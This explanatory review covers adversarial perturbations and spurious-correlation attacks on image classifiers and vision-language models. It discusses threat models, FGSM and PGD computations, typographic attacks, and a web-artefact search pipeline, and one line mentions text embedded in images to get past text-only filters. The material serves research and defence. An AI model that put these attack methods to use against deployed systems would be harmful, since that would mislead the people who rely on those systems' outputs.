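# Adversarial Perturbations and Spurious-Correlation Attacks: Threat Models, Access and Attacker Knowledge

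## The two kinds of attack and what a threat model specifies

Adversarial perturbations and spurious-correlation attacks both make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer by changing its input. To make an adversarial perturbation, an attacker computes a small change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, that causes the error. A spurious-correlation attack (correlation attack, for short) adds, removes or changes something, such as a logo or a watermark, that happened to accompany a certain answer in the model's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early attacks on the inputs of learned models to work on spam filters in 2004. It dates the gradient-based methods that made the subject popular to 2013, when two research groups found them independently.

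Writers often distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker needs. On this account, a perturbation attack requires knowledge of the model's inner workings, while a correlation attack requires only the ability to try inputs and see the outputs. If that is right, far more people can mount a correlation attack, and keeping a model secret protects a company only against perturbation attacks.

### Classifiers, scores and gradients

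Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A classifier computes a score for each class, usually scaled to read as a confidence, and returns the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Training runs the model on labelled examples (the training data), measures how wrong the scores are, and changes the weights to reduce that error, called the loss.

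Ordinary training doesn't distinguish features that make a label correct from features that merely occur with it. The shape of a horse is a core feature of horse pictures because it is part of what "horse" means. A photographer's watermark that appears mostly on horse pictures is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training data, so a model that relies on it will do well as long as new pictures come from the same source.

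A model's internals are its weights and its architecture (the layout of the computation). Anyone who has them can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient is a list with one entry for every number in the image, giving how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. An attacker can use it to work out how to change the image to make the model's answer worse. For a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, the list has 120,000 entries.

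### One photograph, attacked twice

Take a photograph of a car that a classifier labels correctly, and an attacker who wants the answer "horse".

One method is to add noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel so slightly that a person still sees the same car. The attacker computes whether to raise or lower each pixel's value so that thousands of tiny effects on the scores add up. Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, because its effects would largely cancel out. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) demonstrates the attack on a photograph of a panda, using the gradient to compute the changes. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. Each value changed by .007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

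The other method leaves nearly all of the picture alone and pastes a small logo in a corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, carried it out on a photograph of a Ferrari, though their purpose was to diagnose a model and not to attack one. They were studying classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a source tag. One classifier, of an older type known as a Fisher vector model, had come to rely on the tag. When the researchers pasted it onto the Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse", and when they cut it out of horse pictures the model's support for "horse" weakened markedly. A neural network that they tuned on the same collection barely reacted to the cut, since its decision rested on the horse and rider.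 So a correlation in the data gives an attacker an opening only where the model has taken it up. (The network had a weakness of its own: it recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image.)

Let f(x) be the class that the model assigns to image x. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, defines a perturbation δ as successful if f(x + δ) differs from the true class, or equals a target class the attacker chose, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of δ, measured by a norm, and the limit ε is the perturbation budget. Under the most common norm for images, the size is the largest change to any single value. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) uses x ⊕ a for the image x with an artefact a, such as a logo, inserted. The attack succeeds if f(x) is the correct class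 and f(x ⊕ a) is the target class. This definition has no budget. A pasted logo changes few pixels, but it can turn a white pixel black, which exceeds any small limit on single values.

According to Suya and colleagues, an attacker keeps to a budget to avoid raising suspicion. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a different reason: if the change is small enough, the altered picture certainly still shows a car, so nobody has to check the label by hand. On that view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, and the whole exercise is a research tool that bears little resemblance to real security problems. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", now prefers to define it as any input that an attacker has deliberately designed to cause a mistake, which covers both doctored cars. "Adversarial perturbation" is the narrower term, for the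 optimised change within a budget.

The best-known artefact is a written word that names the wrong class, and using one is called a typographic attack. The attack works on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, and newer models are still vulnerable. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, on which 99 such models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy.

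### Goal, knowledge, capabilities, strategy

How easy an attack is depends on who attempts it and what they have to work with. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which they use to judge an attack or a defence. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides a threat model into four parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy.

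Attackers' goals range from stealing a model or exposing its training data to making the model useless for everyone. The two attacks here share a narrower goal, a wrong prediction on a chosen input, which NIST classifies as an integrity violation. An untargeted attacker needs only some error, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one. In Goodfellow's example of a face-recognition lock, an intruder must be mistaken for someone allowed to enter, not just for a random stranger. Adding a spurious feature suits the targeted goal because it pushes the prediction towards the class the feature accompanied in training, whereas removing one only weakens the correct answer.

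The usual reference on attacker knowledge is *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, by Šrndić and Laskov. It lists three things an attacker may know about a classifier: the set of features it uses, the data it learned from, and the learning algorithm with its parameters. Knowledge of each may be high or low, which yields eight scenarios. Knowledge counts as high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage, even if it is incomplete. The paper tests attacks on PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. An attacker who knew only some of the features, and could alter about a third of them at least partly, lowered the scores of malicious files from almost 100% to a median of about 33%. Also knowing the training data and the type of algorithm lowered the median to about 28%.

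The scheme also applies to images, except that a classifier that reads raw pixels has no secret list of input features, so the attacker only has the training data and the algorithm to learn about. An attacker crafting adversarial perturbations can compute gradients from the weights, which belong with the algorithm and its parameters. A spurious-correlation attack draws on knowledge of the training data, such as which logos appeared with which labels.

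Capabilities are what the attacker can do, as opposed to what they know. NIST lists six: control of the training data, its labels, the model, the model's source code and the test inputs, and the ability to submit queries. Both attacks on the car photograph require control of the test input. In other fields, that control has limits. A malicious PDF must still cause harm after the attacker alters it, so Šrndić and Laskov inserted dummy content that PDF readers ignore.

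Strategy is the plan that combines the other three parts. An attacker who has the model's weights can follow the gradient. An attacker without them may build a surrogate model to stand in for the target and hope that inputs that fool the surrogate will also fool the target, which is called transfer. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that threat models framed this way describe the attacker's relation to a model, while a real attacker faces a whole system of filters, human reviewers and other components, where some inputs never reach the model.

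Goodfellow would also have a threat model specify the order of moves. If the attacker commits first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Defence becomes extremely difficult when the defender commits first and the attacker adapts, and he names this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

### Levels of access

Researchers commonly call an attacker's access white-box if it includes full knowledge of the model, black-box if it includes none, and grey-box if it falls somewhere between the two. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, and in many papers that use the term, the attacker has a good deal of access, so it is clearer to state what the attacker can access.

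| Level of access | What the attacker obtains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and architecture, and with them exact gradients | A model that its developer has published in full |
| Scores | Confidences for all classes, or for the top few, on each input submitted | A commercial image-labelling service |
| Label only | The chosen class and nothing else | A face-recognition tool that answers "match" or "no match" |
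| None | No answer of any kind before the final attempt | A malware filter on a victim's machine |

Score access and label-only access are both forms of query access. Scores are more informative because they can change even when the label does not. An attacker whose noise has lowered the score for "car" from 90% to 80% knows that the noise is moving the input in a useful direction. Most commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes, but Suya and colleagues found only one attack explicitly designed for that setting among the 164 they surveyed. Services also charge for queries and limit their rate, and a long run of odd inputs may attract attention.

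NIST's definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data, which the table's does not. This difference matters here because an attacker can compute a gradient from the weights without knowing which images the model was trained on.

An attacker with no access to the target can still use any data and models they already have. Suya and colleagues therefore also classify attackers by how closely their data resembles the target's training data and whether they have enough of it to train a useful surrogate. A pretrained model downloaded from the internet counts too, because it gives the attacker the benefit of data they didn't have to collect.

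All of this describes access at discovery, the access an attacker needs to find an attack that works. Access at use, the access needed to carry it out, may be much less. As Goodfellow points out, an attacker who has found one input that fools the model can reuse it at every later encounter.

### Evasion and poisoning

Both doctored photographs are evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained model. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. NIST describes an early case in which researchers fed a spam filter junk messages full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail.

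A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that closely resembles a correlation attack. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to some of the training pictures so that the model associates it with a class, and later adds the same pattern to any input that should receive that class. This second step is indistinguishable from pasting the source tag on the Ferrari. However, the backdoor attacker has to create the link between the pattern and the class, which according to NIST requires control of both training and test data. A correlation attacker exploits a link that was already in the data by accident.

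### The contrast as three premises

Qraitem and colleagues state the contrast between the two attacks most directly. Their method searches a large collection of web images for logos and scraps of text that push a model towards a chosen class, and the attacker "only needs to know how to query the model". Adversarial attacks, they write, use artificial noise designed through "model intrinsics" such as gradients, which requires a sophisticated understanding of how neural networks work. They call the two kinds of attack "fundamentally different" because adversarial attacks disrupt the mechanics of the network, while theirs arises from accidental correlations in uncurated training data.

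*When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision-language models, makes the same distinction. It notes that typographic attacks do not require gradient-based tools, need much less computation, and are open "even to untrained users". The survey considers a wider class of attack, including harmful requests written into an image to get past filters that check only text.

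Set out in full, the account has three premises:

1. Making an adversarial perturbation requires the model's internals.
2. Making a correlation attack requires only queries to the model.
3. The two attacks have different causes, and therefore need different defences.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about threat models, and the conclusion that correlation attacks are open to more people needs both. The gap between the two attacks would narrow if attackers could create perturbations without access to the model's internals, or if correlation attacks required more than queries. Each premise also combines access with skill, although a person can have a model's weights without knowing what a gradient is. The word "query" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere in the same paper Qraitem and colleagues say that their attacks require only queries to a dataset, which are different from queries to the target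 model.

Premise 3 is about causes, and whether it holds does not depend on the claims about access. Qraitem and colleagues state outright the first half, that the causes differ. It is an inference that different causes call for different defences, but their own defence fits it. They add a description of the artefact to the model's prompt, which targets logos and text that a detector or the model itself can describe. Together, the premises would mean that keeping the weights secret blocks perturbations but not logos, and that training a model to withstand faint noise does not change its reliance on watermarks.

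## How adversarial perturbations are computed from gradients

An attacker who has a classifier's weights can find an adversarial perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. Let x be an image, y its correct label and L the loss. An untargeted attacker looks for the change δ that will

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Every value of x + δ must also stay within the range an image file can hold, usually scaled to [0, 1]. The attacker keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. Like the scores, the loss responds to changes too small to flip the label, so the attacker can use it to work out which direction to change the image in.

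Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the problem in this form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It is still the standard form; for example, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines an adversarial example as its solution. A targeted attacker replaces y with their desired class t and minimises L(x + δ, t). Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, treats untargeted and targeted attacks as the same problem with the sign of the loss reversed.

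### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly use two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Which of two changes is larger can depend on whether they are measured by the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values. Changing every value by 0.02 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.02 and an ℓ2 size of 2, while turning a single white pixel black has a size of 1 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore 50 times as large as the noise by the ℓ∞ norm, but half as large by the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ budget thus favours faint noise spread over the whole image. According to Vorobeychik, the preference for these two norms in computer vision grew out of research convention rather than any analysis of threats.

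### The first gradient attacks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file and gave it a score, with a positive score meaning "malicious". The attack lowered the score by gradient descent in small steps, and moved any result that exceeded the maximum distance from the original file back to the edge of the allowed region. It only added keywords, because removing content could break the file, so distance was the total number added. Under that limit, the best attack on a linear detector adds the keyword whose weight lowers the score most until that keyword reaches its maximum count, then moves on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection.

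This simple version worked less well against neural networks. Their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled on most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues overcame this by adding a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model could therefore still benefit from having suitable data.

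Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, chose a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change to the image, by the ℓ2 norm, that would make the network output that label. Since this is hard to solve exactly, they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for a suitable weighting. For every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that made it misclassify each image they tried.

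In one experiment on handwritten digits, computed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times stronger, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but 51% were still classified correctly.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows where this gap comes from. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it takes 10,000 input values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "car". The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image.

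An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but the 10,000 changes add up to a drop of 2.

Now suppose the attacker picks each direction by tossing a coin. About half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The net change in the score is typically about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which is a hundred times smaller than before, even though the noise is just as strong.

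The logistic function, which is usually used to convert scores into confidences, converts a score of 1 into 73% confidence in "car". The aligned change lowers the score to −1 and the confidence to 27%, so the answer flips. A typical random change leaves the confidence at about 73%.

The gap between the aligned and random effects widens as the number of inputs grows. Goodfellow and colleagues give the aligned effect as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. This effect grows in proportion to n, even though no input changes by more than ε, while the random effect grows only with the square root of n. If the example had 40,000 inputs, the aligned effect would be 8 and the random effect 0.04.

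Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers in general, random noise must be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs to do the same damage. They extended the result to classifiers whose boundary between classes curves only slightly. In the example, the factor is 100, so random changes would have to be about 2 in size, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

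However, the attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If 60% are correct, 6,000 changes move the score in the intended direction and 4,000 move it the other way, for a net change of 0.4. This is a fifth of the full effect but twenty times the effect of random guessing, so a rough estimate of the gradient, from queries or from another model, can be useful.

### The fast gradient sign method

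For a linear classifier the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, whatever the input. In a neural network it varies from image to image, so the attacker has to compute it for the image at hand. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this once and then treats the network as if it were linear:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method has four steps:

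1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find how the loss responds to each input value. This is backpropagation, which training also uses, though training needs the gradient for the weights.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply the signs by ε, add them to the image, and cut off any value that leaves the valid range.

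Jia's university lecture *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example with four pixels. If their gradients are 1.2, −2.8, 0 and 2.3, the changes that raise the output are +ε, −ε, 0 and +ε. These changes depend only on the signs of the gradients because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so changing a less influential pixel by less than ε would not allow a larger change to another.

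Only the second step requires access to the model's internals. For the usual loss, the first step requires only the score of the correct class, which a service may return, and the last two steps are arithmetic. The second step doesn't take much mathematical skill either, because standard machine-learning software runs backpropagation automatically.

For a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the best possible ℓ∞ perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A person can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost purely black and white. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes.

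The researchers took this success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation by tracing how a network's output changes along a straight line from the original image. Contrary to the explanation, the image and its FGSM version did not lie on the same linear stretch, and the output bent more often in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The attack still works, but the gradient at the original image only imperfectly predicts how the output changes further away.

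### Projected gradient descent

The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD) for this:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the budget if a step has left it. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

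Under the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each value to within ε of the original. If ε is 0.02 and the step size α is 0.005, five upward steps would raise a pixel to 0.025 above its original value, so projection brings it back to 0.02 above. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attacker scales δ down to length ε if it is longer than that, and usually steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs.

The attack normally starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, and the attacker may run it several times and keep the image with the highest loss. Each step requires access to the model's internals to compute a new gradient. Ten runs of 40 steps therefore require 400 gradients, each at a different image, while FGSM requires one.

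A search like this could get stuck on a poor solution. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist that a gradient search would not find.

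The same method works with other losses. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, to make it describe, for example, a photograph of a dog as one of a cat. Their loss compares the model's internal representation of the altered photograph with its representation of a real cat picture, region by region. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's internals both to define the goal and to compute the gradient. An attempt succeeded only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. With ε = 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range, 38% of attempts succeeded, and with 16/255, 72% did. A PGD attack aimed at the model's text output succeeded only around 24% of the time, even with ε = 16/255. On video, changing each pixel by at most one brightness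 step was enough in 36% of cases.

### What the budget assumes about the attacker

Zhang and colleagues present their ε as the size of the perturbation needed to replace one object with another, not the size a deployable attack would need. Their altered images don't have to survive compression or resizing, which could disturb such fine changes. The usual threat model assumes the same exact control over a digital input, though this assumption is often unstated, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. It also assumes that the attacker starts with an image they did not choose and must keep the changes too small for anyone to notice.

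Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers face that second limit. They sort attackers into five groups by the inputs they may submit, from changes nobody can distinguish from the original to any input at all. They describe plausible cases for four of the groups, but found no compelling example of a real product or service that someone would want to attack with indistinguishable changes.

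Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Subtlety may help these attackers avoid blame or continue longer, but if a faint change fails, they can make a larger one.

Even when an attacker needs to go unnoticed, the norm of a perturbation is a poor measure of how visible it is to people. For example, shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to spot but counts as a large change under the usual norms.

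Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence built around the budget against an attacker who ignores it. They drew a straight line at a random angle across each digit shown to a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The digits remained readable, and it took a median of six tries to produce an error, without using the weights or the training data. The gradient is therefore valuable partly because of the budget, since an attacker who may change the picture visibly can sometimes succeed without the gradient.

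Goodfellow gives the usual reply, that the bound is part of a research tool and doesn't describe an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, add that he and his FGSM co-authors hoped solutions to this toy problem would carry over to other problems, but by 2018 the solutions seemed not to. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, call the threat model "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise. If a researcher claims that a model withstands every change up to a given ε, anyone can try to disprove the claim. A deliberate search also finds failures that random sampling misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

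A better definition that is equally precise is hard to find. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that nobody can formally specify when two images look alike to a person, and that a second neural network used to judge similarity could itself be fooled. Research on language models lacks this precision. According to *Position* (2025), it has no single well-defined task and no bounds on the input, which makes it difficult even to agree on what counts as a successful attack.

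Carlini and colleagues write that a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This is sound for an attacker who uploads image files, because they can make any change within the budget. It is less certain for someone who has to put a sticker on a road sign, since a camera will not reproduce a change of 2/255 pixel by pixel. Passing a test within the budget proves even less about real attacks, as the lines across the digits show. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks defences by this kind of test, describes robustness to small perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient".

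Researchers also choose to give the attacker the weights in these tests. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Since the white-box setting is a choice about how to test defences, its use in this literature is not evidence that an attacker without the weights would fail.

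## How attacks use correlations in the training data

An attacker who has the gradient can compute a harmful change for almost any image. A correlation attack is possible only if the model happened to learn a link between some feature and a class, and the attacker can add or remove that feature without changing what the picture shows. Finding one requires someone to decide which features that predict a label are irrelevant to its meaning.

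### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two quantities is spurious if it arises from chance or a third factor, rather than from one quantity causing the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both follow the phase of the moon. Because this link is stable, a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well. A correlation can therefore be spurious in this sense and never cause an error.

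Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held on new data, matched what a person would use, or caused social harm.

These standards can conflict. One model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals relied on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because its position differed slightly between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, and no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it. Its position could still predict the disease in new patients at the same three hospitals, so testing generalisation there would not reveal the model's reliance on it.

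An attacker wants to change the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, so for attacks, relevance determines whether a feature is spurious. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) formally defines this as an association ⟨y, a⟩ between a class label y and an attribute a that is "non-predictive" of y. Since a does predict y in the training set, the definition requires a view about what y should depend on.

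Training data alone doesn't determine which features are core and which are spurious. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel stands in a desert, "animal on grass" fits the label "cow" as well as the animal's shape does. The grass is spurious only because the developer intends to classify animals. If the developer wanted to sort the same photographs by landscape, grass would be the core feature and the animal's shape would be spurious.

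### From counts to a wrong answer

Take a training set of 10,000 images in which a logo appears mostly, but not only, on images of class A:

| | With the logo | Without the logo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| All other classes | 10 | 8,990 | 9,000 |

A naive Bayes classifier learns directly from such counts. It starts with the logarithm of the overall odds of class A, 1,000/9,000, which is about −2.2. For each feature, it adds the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's frequency in class A and its frequency elsewhere, treating the features as independent. The total is the log-odds for A, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of A and the probability of not-A. If the total is positive, A is more likely than not-A.

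The logo appears in 9% of class A pictures and about 0.11% of the rest, a ratio of 81, so its presence contributes ln 81 ≈ 4.39 to the log-odds of class A. Its absence contributes ln(0.910/0.9989) ≈ −0.09. Pasting the logo onto a picture replaces the second term with the first, which raises the log-odds by about 4.5.

Suppose the total for a photograph of a car without the logo is −3, including the starting value, which corresponds to a 5% probability of A. Adding the logo raises the total to about 1.5 and the probability to 82%. The evidence from the car itself is unchanged, but the logo outweighs it.

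The classifier is vulnerable even though most pictures of class A have no logo, because the effect of adding the logo depends only on the ratio of its frequency in class A to its frequency in the other classes. If the logo were ten times rarer, with 9 examples in class A and 1 elsewhere, adding it would still raise the log-odds of A by 4.4. If it appeared in 9% of every class, adding it would have no effect, even though the same 90 pictures of class A would carry it. Removing the logo from a picture of class A lowers the log-odds by 4.5, so that attack succeeds only when the rest of the evidence for A is weak.

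How much a neural network relies on a feature depends on what other features are available. Training gives weight to a logo only as far as this lowers the loss, and if the object's shape already determines the class, the logo may lower it little further. Counting how often a feature appears with a class therefore only identifies candidates, and an attacker has to test them on the model to confirm that it relies on them. For example, one classifier relied on the source tag on the horse pictures, while another trained on the same collection almost ignored it.

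### How few examples are enough

Neural networks can also learn very rare correlations. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) used three standard datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and trained networks on the result. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. With their strongest noise pattern, one to three training examples were enough to raise this count significantly in all six combinations of dataset and class they tried. Networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small marks in a corner.

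An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this effect. On CIFAR-10, one of the three collections, every model scored between 87.6% and 89.3% on unaltered test images, regardless of how many training examples carried the pattern. But a rise of 0.1 in probability is often too small to change a model's answer, and accuracy on images with the pattern began to drop noticeably only after about 10 to 100 training examples carried it.

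The researchers repeated the experiment with natural photographs, each labelled with an object and a setting such as autumn, rock or water. They removed one setting from the training data, then put back a few pictures with that setting, all from one class. For example, autumn would appear only with aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures were enough to make the model assign significantly more of the other pictures with that setting to that class. The other four trials showed no significant increase, so an attacker who knows of a rare coincidence in the data cannot rely on it to mislead the model.

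### From distribution shift to attack

A model that relies on a spurious feature can fail without any attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a photo may show a cow on a beach instead of in a pasture, or a hospital may use an X-ray model trained on another hospital's images. A correlation attack exploits the same weakness, but the attacker chooses the change because of the error it causes.

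A shift in backgrounds can greatly lower an image classifier's accuracy. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested this by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and were grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. Models trained on backgrounds alone reached 40–50% accuracy, against 11% for guessing, so backgrounds carry information about the object. Models trained on full pictures scored 13 to 22 percentage points lower when backgrounds were drawn at random from all nine classes than when they came from the object's own class.

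For 87.5% of the objects, a search for the worst background found one that made the model predict the background's class. A single background from an insect picture made the model label 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. An attacker must be able to try many backgrounds on each object to reach the 87.5% rate, but can reuse the insect background without a new search.

Writing in an image can cause similar errors without an attacker. ImageNet classifiers tend to predict "carton" when an image contains Chinese characters, because training images of that class often had a Chinese watermark. The typographic attack causes such errors deliberately by adding words to an image. It became well known through CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI that classifies an image by choosing the short description that fits it best. CLIP learned from web images and their captions, which often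 repeat words visible in the picture, so a written word is strong evidence for a description that contains it. The attacker doesn't need to search for words that work, but the defender also knows which words to look for.

### Mining the web for artefacts

Qraitem and colleagues designed their search of web images to find artefacts that a defender could not list in advance, so it leaves out words that spell out the class name. It has three stages:

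1. Collect candidates. The researchers used CLIP to search CC12M, a public collection of web images with captions, for pictures matching prompts such as "a photo of a graphic", and kept the best-matching 1%. In a check of 1,000 of these by hand, fewer than 2% were irrelevant. Text-recognition software then sorted the candidates into plain text, graphics with text and graphics without, and the researchers discarded any text that exactly matched a class name. About 87,000 artefacts remained.
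2. Score them. For a target class such as "smiling", they pasted each artefact at a random place on pictures of the other classes, and recorded how often the model then answered "smiling". Ten pictures per class were enough for a stable estimate, though the number of candidates makes the search costly in queries.
3. Place them. For the best artefacts, they tried a set of positions and kept the one with the highest success rate. The top centre of the image usually worked best, perhaps because headlines and watermarks often appear near the top of web images.

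A pasted logo might cause an error by covering something important, such as the mouth in a smiling face. To rule this out, the researchers also covered the same area with a blank mask and kept only the pictures that the model still classified correctly. They measured the attack success rate on these pictures, none of which had been used in the search. If the logo changes the model's answer to the target class on one of these pictures, the content of the logo must be responsible.

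They tested the artefacts on five tasks: judging a person's gender, age group or whether they are smiling, and recognising aircraft models and countries. The artefacts measured a tenth of the image's size, and success rates reached 90%. The three types differed both in strength and in how they relate to the target class:

| Type of artefact | Examples found, with the target class | Success |
|---|---|---|
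| Text | "senors" (senior), "BING" (Boeing), "Small" (smiling) | Highest |
| Graphic with text | A "Japan Cloud" logo (Japan), a "Happy Bakery" logo (smiling) | Intermediate |
| Graphic without text | Brown logos (brown hair), medical symbols (senior) | Lowest |

Text combined with a graphic came close to 100% in some cases. Artefacts worked less well when they were smaller or more transparent, and the drop was largest for graphics without text.

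The table also casts doubt on Qraitem and colleagues' explanation that the attacks exploit accidental correlations in web data. "Senors" works because it looks like "senior". The filter removed exact class names but not misspellings, so the most successful type closely resembles the typographic attack that the search was meant to go beyond. Some of the graphics are not accidental correlations either. The Airbus logo worked for the class Airbus, and on a real aircraft that logo is reasonable evidence of who built it. Medical symbols for "senior" and brown logos for "brown hair" are better examples of a spurious feature, but graphics of this type were the least effective.

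The score also measures how the model responds to an artefact, not how often the artefact accompanied the class in training. A high score is good evidence of an exploitable association, but where the model learned it must be inferred.

The attacks succeeded more often on the three tasks about people than on the aircraft and country tasks. The researchers suggest that text appears with people more often on the web, and that recognising an aircraft depends on finer visual detail. The number of possible answers may also matter, because the gender and smiling tasks have only two each, so any error produces the target class.

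CLIP was the most vulnerable model. SigLIP, which learns from images and text with a different training objective from CLIP's, and LLaVA, which joins an image model to a language model, were somewhat less vulnerable. Curating the training data more strictly made little difference, probably because the curators had selected for image quality and had no reason to remove logos. Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text, presumably because they are better at reading it, so improving a model's general ability can make this attack easier.

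Artefacts found on one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. Effectiveness fell most on SigLIP, but success rates there were still substantial. An attacker can therefore search for artefacts on a model they control and use them against one they have never queried. As a defence, the researchers tried describing the artefact in the prompt, which lowered success rates by at most 15%.

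### Starting from the dataset

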